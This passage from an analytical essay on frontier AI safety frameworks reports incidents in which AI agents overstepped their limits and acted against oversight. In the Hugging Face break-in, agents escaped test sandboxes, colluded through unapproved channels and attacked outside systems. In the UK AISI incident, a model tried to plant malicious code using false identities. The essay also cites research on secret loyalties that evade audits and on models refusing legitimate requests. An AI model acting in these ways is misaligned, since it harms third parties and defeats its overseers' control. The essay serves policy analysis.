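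Still, under OpenAI's 2023 rules, a High rating for persuasion would have blocked a release only until safeguards brought the risk down. The 2025 version works similarly, and OpenAI lists monitoring of users as one possible safeguard. It could therefore have kept persuasion as a category and relied on the same investigations it now uses. But before releasing the model, it would have had to test it and then show its Safety Advisory Group that the monitoring was likely to work.

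That arrangement would suit the evidence better than either approach alone. A developer could run a human study before a major release and after updates that change how a model converses. If the model proved much more persuasive than earlier models or paid human persuaders, the developer would review its monitoring and who gets access. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary at first, but managers would have to explain before release why they were going ahead. Without a limit, OpenAI could discover that a new model was twice as persuasive as the last one and have no published commitment to act before releasing it.

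## Harms that build up slowly or across society

Some regimes list manipulation, but developers' frameworks mostly leave out three other hazards that build up slowly or spread across society. First, some people become emotionally dependent on a chatbot or have a mental-health crisis while using one. Second, a small group could use AI to seize power or make its hold on power permanent. Third, people in general could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI does more of the work.

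A coup takes place on a particular day, but the conditions for it might take years to develop, as governments automate their armed forces and offices.

### Emotional dependence and mental-health crises

Chatbots are available at any hour, never lose patience and tend to agree with their users. A lonely person may find a chatbot easier to talk to than other people, see their friends less and so have more reason to go back to it. Agreement can also harm someone who is developing a delusion, because they need a person who will question it and a model that has learned to please its users may confirm it.

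OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides the best data on how common these problems are. The company estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of each problem in a given week. It also tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area and used an automated grader to judge how often the responses were acceptable.

| Area | Users showing signs each week | Acceptable responses, August 2025 version | Acceptable responses, October 2025 version |
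|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that about 560,000 of them showed signs of psychosis or mania each week, and about 1.2 million were in each of the other two groups.

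OpenAI's estimates are based on signs in conversations rather than diagnoses, and it warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. Rare conditions are hard to count because even a good detector raises many false alarms. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are at risk, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 users who are at risk and nearly 10,000 who are not, so only about 12% of the people it flagged would be at risk.

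The figures also don't show how many of these people would have been in distress without ChatGPT. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental-health condition. Some studies link heavy use of companion chatbots, which are designed for emotional conversation, to loneliness and less contact with other people. In other studies, chatbots reduced loneliness or had no measurable effect on dependence. But vulnerable people may use chatbots more, and chatbots may be more likely to amplify their symptoms.

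In a 2025 controlled trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to have different kinds of conversation with it for four weeks. People who used it more each day reported more loneliness and dependence and less socialising. But participants chose how much to use it, so it is unclear whether heavier use caused these outcomes or lonelier people simply used it more.

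Courts have begun to consider individual cases. In 2024, a mother in Florida sued the companion-chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become strongly attached to one of its characters, died by suicide. A federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle.

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI over his suicide. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the company never ended the conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility.

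A settlement or a complaint does not establish that a chatbot caused a death. But developers can test the issue raised by the allegation about flagged messages, which is whether their safeguards respond when warning signs build up over weeks. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the situations where the company's safeguards can fall short. OpenAI later built a set of difficult long conversations and estimated that its newest models responded reliably in more than 95% of them.

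In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. The system card for GPT-5.1, released the following month, included the new tests. OpenAI now measures these hazards, but its Preparedness Framework sets no score for them at which the company must delay a release.

The table may overstate the improvements, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad responses. If it chose them partly because the older model had failed on them, the newer model would look better for that reason alone. Clinicians who compared the October version with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a difference of a few points between two models may mean little.

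Even so, a developer could set a rough threshold now. With a pass mark of 80% in each area, the August version would have failed all three tests and the October version would have passed them. The developer would need to keep some conversations secret and replace others regularly, so that models did not learn the test.

A comparison after release could catch problems that the test missed. The developer could give the new model to a million randomly chosen users and compare them with a million who still had the old one. If 0.15% of users with the old model showed heightened attachment, the developer would have more than a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 0.17% among users with the new one, provided that its detector worked equally well on both models. A trial of this size could detect a change in signs of dependence, but not in deaths, which are too rare. If the rate of heightened attachment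 rose by more than an agreed amount, the developer would have to stop the rollout and investigate.

### Concentration of power

An AI-aided coup would need fewer accomplices than an ordinary one, so fewer people could refuse or warn the government. Suppose a plot needs 100 accomplices, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is about 0.6%. If AI systems did most of the work and the plot needed only five accomplices, that chance would rise to about 77%.

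*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how companies use their models internally, describes this danger and a less deliberate one. A government might come to depend on one company's AI for critical operations, which would give the company political power even if nobody planned it. Both dangers can arise before a model is on sale, because the company's own staff can use it first, so a test just before public release could come too late.

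Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set out three conditions for power concentration to count as extreme. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company with a commanding share of the market for AI chips might meet the first condition but not the other two.

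The last condition makes AI different from many earlier means of taking power. Dictators quarrel with their generals, face strikes and grow old. Stead and Hobbs argue that loyal AI systems could replace the generals, automation could make strikes ineffective, and the values built into the AI systems could outlast the dictator.

A model might also have a "secret loyalty", meaning that it covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation while appearing to work normally. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted such a loyalty in a model and found that black-box audits mostly missed it.

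None of the twelve company frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compared lists concentration of power as a risk. The main categories in the current frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also omit it. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) includes it, but that document is a template for a hypothetical developer, and METR based it mainly on the EU code, which gives concentration of power as an example.

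Companies address concentration of power outside their frameworks. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI writes that it does not want to see power concentrated "among a few companies, governments, or individuals". Anthropic states that its models should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. These are statements of principle, and neither company's framework specifies a test result that would oblige the company to act on them.

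Researchers have already built some possible tests. The political scientist Andrew Hall created *The Dictatorship Eval* (2026), which tests whether models will help with tasks inspired by the methods of authoritarian governments. The tasks include building a mass surveillance system and using a company's data to find and target its critics. Hall makes each request at six levels of difficulty, from open to seemingly innocuous. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted many of the open requests, while Grok and DeepSeek models refused relatively few.

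*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) adapts this work into 96 requests in eight groups, including military coups, election manipulation and the suppression of opponents. It also uses a separate set of 144 requests in English, Chinese and French to test whether a model still refuses a request after someone rewords it. A developer would need both kinds of test, because people planning a coup are unlikely to tell the model their purpose.

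*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5% of requests to take power away from someone without gaining it, and 23.6% of requests for "power grabbing", in which the user gains power at another party's expense. They refused 13.8% of requests for power grabs against an individual and 41.3% of those against a whole society.

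The models also refused 20.3% of comparison requests, which involved no shift of power but raised other concerns, so some of their refusals reflect general caution. But refusals of the comparison requests did not rise with the number of people affected, which suggests that the models respond to the scale of a power grab. The odds of refusing a power grab roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent.

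These percentages are not failure rates, because the requests do not specify any means and many ambitions that take power from someone else are legitimate, such as winning a rival's contract or a job above one's own. Martorell and colleagues also sent only single messages and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. A model might behave differently after weeks of working for a government department with access to the department's records.

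A high refusal rate can even be a bad sign, because a model that refuses to help people get around rules, whoever made them, would be useful to someone who had just seized power. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) tested whether models would help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, although in most cases they engaged with the reasons the rule did not deserve obedience.

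A threshold would therefore need to cover both refusing unlawful orders and helping with legitimate requests. A developer could write 300 scenarios in which an official gives the model a plainly unlawful order, such as to falsify an election count. If the model refused all 300, the developer could be 95% confident that the model would obey fewer than 1% of similar orders. The developer would pair these with 300 legitimate requests, including some from people trying to resist an abuse of power, and set a minimum for how often the model should help.

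This test would not protect against people who can retrain the model or remove its safeguards. To guard against them, the developer could set a capability threshold, such as the model being able to do most of the work of a security agency's analysts. Above that threshold, anyone changing the model's training or using an unrestricted version would need a second person's approval and a permanent record. An outside auditor could check the approvals and records.

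### The gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, build their argument from six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems currently produce results that suit people fairly well, but they do not do so automatically.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems depend on human labour and thought.
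3. If AI does more of the work, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems spread from one system to another. A company that grows richer can lobby for rules that make it richer still.
6. If several systems drift in the same direction, people may lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to meet their basic needs.

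Much of the argument depends on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues note that around 60% of US economic output has gone to workers for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies serve consumers because consumers have money, which most of them earn by working. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve in the army and police, so they have reason to educate their citizens and avoid provoking them too far.

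The paper's nearest real example is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxpayers. Governments of such states can often ignore their citizens. But Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, so dependence on taxpayers cannot be the only thing that keeps a government responsive. Norway was also democratic before it found oil, which suggests that institutions may survive the change if they are already strong.

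The same reasoning applies to culture and shared knowledge. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, and an idea that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems produce, select and pass on much of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading without human supporters.

Some early evidence points to smaller effects on knowledge and judgment. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took more effort. Another study found that a chatbot's suggestions changed both what people wrote and what they believed. All three are compatible with Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but none comes close to showing that a society is losing control of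 its institutions.

Models can also limit what people write about politics. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse to write criticism of repressive governments and their leaders as they were to refuse to write criticism of other governments and leaders. People in many countries use the same few models to write, so these refusals can affect more people than the same practice at a single newspaper would.

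One objection to gradual disempowerment is that earlier technologies also destroyed jobs and usually left people better off. Kulveit and colleagues answer that calculators and looms replaced narrow tasks and left people to do the rest, whereas AI may eventually do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply. The argument depends on how completely AI replaces people, because they keep some bargaining power if they remain necessary for even a modest share of important work.

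Another objection is that one system can correct another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would shift the problem onto the state, because citizens who lived on government payments would lose the influence they had as taxpayers. The payments would still be far better than poverty, but citizens would need other ways to hold the government to account.

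Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so a society is unlikely to gradually become powerless without serious conflict. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect competition to weaken it, because a company that keeps people in charge may lose business to a faster rival, and a country that limits AI may fall behind its neighbours.

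Jedlička argues in a way that makes a quiet, unopposed decline less plausible, but does not show that the opposition would win. Jedlička also expects some of the worst disruption to come from people reacting to the approach of advanced AI. If Jedlička is right, the future will be more turbulent and harder to predict, but not necessarily safer.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the decline directly. Governments could track AI's share of economic output, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. They could also measure how much popular culture people still create and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. The level at which any of these becomes dangerous is an open research question, according to the paper.

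A government could still set provisional limits. It might order a public review once AI systems decide more than a tenth of welfare claims without a person checking them, or once the share of AI decisions that officials overturn falls close to zero. A rate that low could mean that officials have stopped checking or that the system has become very accurate. A reviewer could find out which by inserting deliberate errors and counting how many the officials catch.

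### Whether to test the model or watch society

One view is that all of these harms are for society to address, because they depend on how people use a model, as with persuasion, and no test of the model alone could detect them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued more generally that AI companies cannot address the risks alone, and has called for common safety standards and closer cooperation with governments, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*.

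The opposing view is that the harm begins with behaviour that developers can test, such as flattering users, encouraging them to rely on the model or obeying unlawful orders. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively agreeable. Users in small trials had liked the update, although some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery that could have blocked the release, but it has since added one.

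The case for testing is strongest for emotional dependence. The harm arises in conversations between one person and one model, and developers already have tests for it and can change how the model responds. Families, schools and health services also affect who becomes dependent, but that does not make the tests less useful.

Model testing and outside oversight each address part of the risk that AI will concentrate power. Developers can test whether a model obeys unlawful orders, but the people most able to misuse it may be the developer's own executives or the government that regulates the company. A company cannot be the only check on its own leaders, so outside auditors, courts and legislatures have to oversee the people who control the model.

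Gradual disempowerment fits the view that these harms are for society to address. A developer can test whether a model urges people to hand over decisions they would rather make themselves, and that would remove one source of pressure towards disempowerment. But in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, the main pressure comes from models that do their work well. An honest, lawful and modest model could pass every test, and employers would then have more reason to replace people with it.

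## Hazards that need several capabilities at once

Testing abilities separately can miss a danger that depends on two of them at once. To break into a company unaided, for example, a model must find a flaw in the company's systems and then keep working for hours or days without direction.

### Why separate thresholds miss joint danger

Suppose a model has probability *c* of finding a usable flaw and, if it does, probability *a* of completing the attack unattended. The attack succeeds with probability *c* × *a*. The developer sets an alert threshold of 0.8 for both *c* and *a*.

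| Hypothetical model | Finds a flaw (*c*) | Works unattended to the end (*a*) | Alarm | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.70 | 0.70 | None | 0.49 |
| Specialist | 0.85 | 0.10 | Yes | 0.085 |

The generalist is almost six times as likely to succeed, but only the specialist sets off an alarm.

Lowering the alarms helps, but less dangerous models would also set them off. To be sure of catching every model more dangerous than the specialist, the developer would have to set both alarms at about 0.29. A model with chances of 0.30 and 0.05 would then set one off, although its attacks would succeed only 1.5% of the time.

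Developers can have the model attempt the whole attack in a realistic simulation, such as the corporate network Meta uses, and set the alarm on the result. This is better than relying on an alarm for one ability to warn of the other. Developers can reasonably expect the two abilities to improve together, but both have also improved together in the generalist. The simulation gives a capable model tools, a hard goal and plenty of time, so the developer also has to make sure that the model attacks nothing outside it.

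### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could exploit software flaws. The company never intended to release the prototype. The test environment had no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

On 8 July, agents (copies of a model that work through a task using software tools) running on these models began to get around the controls and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for the answers to their test compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July and called the incident unprecedented.

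Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI blames an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up, and messages from agents that drew other agents away from their assigned work. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

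OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the same cyber test, but the on-call team advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down, made some repairs and resumed cyber testing two days later. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own models until 20 July.

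OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of some models, but not in every run that used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated the model that escaped, so the monitoring did not cover it. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That might have been enough time to prevent the breach, but staff had also received alerts in June and July and let the testing continue or resume.

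### Which of OpenAI's categories applied

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divided the danger among several categories.

| Category | Status | How it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Covered the skill needed for the break-ins |
| Long-range Autonomy | Research | Covered long periods of work without human direction, but had no threshold |
| Undermining Safeguards | Research | Covered attempts to defeat the controls on a model, but had no threshold |
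| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Research | Excluded severe harm that a model causes with the help of a tracked ability, such as hacking |

OpenAI had already warned in the cyber section of its framework that a model with both strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might bypass the company's monitoring and its sandboxes, which are closed environments for running untrusted software. A model that escaped could make it harder for OpenAI to track and reduce every other risk.

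The framework also requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. A model with a High cyber rating needs these safeguards if the company uses it internally at large scale. In February, critics complained that OpenAI had not applied them to GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with that rating. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it had not demonstrated.

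The wording partly supports both sides. The list of required safeguards does not mention autonomy, but the description of the danger does. OpenAI's reading makes the safeguards depend on two capabilities, when the company had set a threshold for only one. In the hypothetical example, this is like requiring safeguards only when *c* and *a* are both high, without defining a high *a*.

It is also unclear whether a test counts as "large-scale internal deployment". If it does not, OpenAI could test a model's cyber capabilities without the misalignment safeguards that the resulting rating would require.

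### Whether the models had crossed a red line

*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the prototype looked "awfully like" a model that met the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, reached the same conclusion from a plain reading of the framework. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

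A model reaches the Critical cyber level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help or, given only a general goal, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. Johnson acknowledged that the flaws in this incident might not have been severe enough to meet the first condition.

The experts' case is stronger on the second. The agents chose their own target and worked for days without direction, and OpenAI's technical report describes the systems they attacked as "hardened production environments". However, the threshold refers to what a model can do, and here many agents worked together. OpenAI could argue that no single agent had shown the whole ability, but the threshold would then be a poor guide to the danger.

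OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating but promised to publish its findings after a review. It later designated Astra its first Critical model, so it had not rated the prototype Critical. By then it had shut the prototype down and restricted access to its weights.

OpenAI says customers never had access to the models in this form. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from its Codex product reduced attempts to compromise outside systems by more than 99%. This is encouraging for customers, but Critical safeguards must also protect people during a model's development.

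### Astra and the pause

Astra, a separate model, was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating. At the same time, it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to confirm the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this test, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, Astra broke through the protections of a well-defended browser and operating system.

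OpenAI decided that it had to guard against severe cyber harm both from people misusing Astra and from Astra taking unauthorised actions itself. It applies the concern about unauthorised actions to development as well as release. This approach partly treats cyber skill and misalignment as a joint hazard.

After its two-week pause in reinforcement learning, OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. On 28 August, it restarted the large run that it had held back for longer. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when it confirmed Astra's rating. OpenAI then judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra.

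In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the rules before any model became Critical, but Astra reached that level before OpenAI finished the rewrite it announced in August.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run could continue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, organises safeguards by stage. OpenAI aims to contain models in sandboxes during research, test their alignment and monitor them during internal use, and protect against misuse and misalignment after release. This staged approach makes a dangerous combination of abilities less likely to fall between categories, because OpenAI can contain a model during research without first rating it.

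### Several models acting together

A group of agents can do much more than any one of them. In the Hugging Face incident, around 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 took part in the attack, according to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026). These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members carried out with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

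Agents that share information can be much more likely to complete an attack than agents that work separately. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each of 1,200 agents has an independent 1% chance of working out any one step. A single agent has a one-in-a-million chance of working out all three. If the agents work separately, there is about a 0.12% chance that at least one of them succeeds. If they share every solution, only one agent needs to solve each step, and the group's chance of completing the attack is above 99.99%.

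Real agents are not independent in this way, since copies of the same model tend to get stuck in the same places. But the OpenAI agents shared credentials and techniques that other agents then used. OpenAI's report warns that such groups can combine weaknesses into a route of attack that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes this taught them to look for other ways to communicate when the tool was unavailable. When it reviewed one of the training runs behind the prototype, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A developer that only counted messages would have missed the change.

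Agents can also help one another without running at the same time. On 19 July, agents from a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service. Testing each model in a clean environment would not reveal this danger.

OpenAI's framework only partly covers this kind of cooperation. Its Research Category on undermining safeguards mentions models that collude with the systems overseeing them, but not agents that cooperate with each other. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests collusion as a separate area.

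Isolating agents from each other more effectively would prevent much of the problem inside a laboratory, because agents could not pool their discoveries without exchanging messages. But customers often want agents to work together and share files. A developer could run the same simulated attack with one agent, ten separate agents and ten agents that share a workspace. If the agents sharing a workspace did much better, the developer could base its threshold on their score.

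### Testing as a source of harm

A test for dangerous abilities can itself cause harm, because testers remove filters, provide powerful tools and set difficult goals. OpenAI found that agents that worked longer on a problem were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the unauthorised discussion.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in the same month. It gave seven models a cyber challenge on a simulated network, with internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

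In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it. A human reviewer refused to approve the code. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents used the accounts and files it left behind. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

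Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 21%, were affected. One of 35 Sol runs was affected. These rates come from a single challenge under unusually permissive conditions, so they are weak evidence of how often the models would behave this way elsewhere. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the agent think it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the rules. But agents sometimes overstepped even when they had everything they needed.

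The institute had not built real-time monitoring for the test. A general security system detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

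The accompanying technical study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), shows why testers cannot rely on the model's judgment. The researchers recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results.

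A developer might therefore be wrong to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model appeared to think it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. They also warn that false justifications could make a model harder to monitor, since a reviewer may find the stated reasoning plausible.

Other developers have had comparable accidents. Anthropic identified four incidents in cyber tests built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organisation's system after an outside tester made a similar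 mistake, according to an article published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026).

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic has argued its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Guardrails on released products offer less reassurance about how models behave in tests, because testers often switch some of them off.

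Proposed legislation could leave the same gap. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the Hugging Face break-in. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to report certain serious incidents, including loss of control, but only if they occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Read literally, this would exempt the incident the sponsors cited. The draft predates OpenAI's disclosure, so the sponsors may not have intended this.

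An exemption for testing is useful because developers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in simulations, and reporting every instance would overwhelm officials with routine results. Legislators could keep the exemption for harm that stays inside the simulation and remove it whenever a model reaches a real person or an outside system.

### Whether the cyber category caught the danger

A defender of OpenAI's framework could argue that its categories worked. OpenAI was testing cyber skills because it had listed them as a risk, and those tests led it to restrict work on Astra before that model had caused any known harm. The Critical threshold also requires a model to act with little or no human guidance, so it already combines technical skill with some autonomy.

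This is a good defence of the category as a guide to Astra's release, but it is less convincing as an account of the whole summer. OpenAI began slowing down because of the Hugging Face break-in. It paused many research runs immediately afterwards, more than two weeks before it announced Astra's possible Critical rating. The rating added restrictions and urgency, but the break-in also contributed to the later two-week training pause.

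A cyber threshold also measures what a model can do rather than what it will try to do without permission. After the incident, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks alongside tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of the tests. Astra is better at hacking and has the higher cyber rating, but it never attempted one, so on this evidence it was the safer model to leave unsupervised.

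OpenAI would need many such tests to be confident of that. If it ran 100 and Astra made no attempt in any of them, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. A model might also behave differently in a real system than in a simulation. But a developer that measured both skill and the tendency to overstep could require stronger containment when either was high. It would have had reason to isolate and monitor Sol before the July test.

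OpenAI's new monitoring rule depends on how capable a model is and whether it uses tools, so the company doesn't have to decide which category a danger belongs to. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. That gives a developer a reason to exempt weaker models, but the prototype went unmonitored because OpenAI had underestimated its abilities. When nobody has measured a new model's abilities, it would be safer to monitor it from the first test.

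## How the lists of risks are revised

The companies that write frontier safety frameworks can also revise them. Since 2023, Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy and OpenAI has published two. Frequent revision allows a company to relax a limit just as a model is about to exceed it, but a company that rarely revises its framework may be using a list of risks that is out of date for its current models.

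### Who can change a list

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's directors and have no financial stake in it. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

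OpenAI gives its managers more control. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate decides. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without the group, although the board can reverse a decision. The company promises to review the framework at least once a year. It published a change log in 2025, but its update procedure does not require one.

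Google DeepMind describes less of its procedure. Its February 2025 framework assigned an internal AGI Safety Council to periodically review how the company applied the framework, but did not specify who approves new versions.

Outsiders can advise these companies but cannot block a change. OpenAI takes feedback from academics, industry bodies and the US government when it decides which abilities to track. Anthropic hires a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its procedures, but not whether the rules are good enough. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Trust has been able to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. These reviewers can publicly criticise a threshold but cannot stop Anthropic from changing it.

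California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. However, OpenAI and Anthropic use separate documents to comply with the law, so they could argue that this requirement does not apply to their main frameworks.

### The changes since 2023

The table lists the main changes to risk categories and thresholds, with the reasons the companies gave.

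| Date | Version | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | First policy, with a threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt | To set some threshold while the company learned more about the threats |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | Tracks cyberattack, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy | To track and prepare for catastrophic risks |
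| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1 | Covers autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research | To detect severe risks before they arise |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Adds AI research; self-copying becomes a "checkpoint" for more testing | AI research could outpace oversight; the old self-copying level did not justify stronger safeguards |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2 | Adds levels for deceptive misalignment; drops autonomy as a separate area | To prepare for models that might deliberately undermine human control |
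| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Adds help to state weapons programmes; splits AI research into two levels | To clarify when models need stronger safeguards |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Splits model autonomy; moves nuclear and radiological weapons to research; removes persuasion | New criteria for tracking a risk |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3 | Adds harmful manipulation; extends its approach to misalignment | New research on manipulation and on models that resist control |
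| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Rewrites the policy; narrows CBRN to chemical and biological weapons | One company cannot control the risk alone |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Redefines acceleration of AI research | Readers found the wording ambiguous |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Uses a lower, "tracked" tier that includes stealth and situational awareness | To cover harm that is significant but not severe |
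| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat more closely |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Names manipulation and loss of control in a separate document | Legal requirements |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Revises the AI research threshold again | To capture the start of rapid self-improvement |
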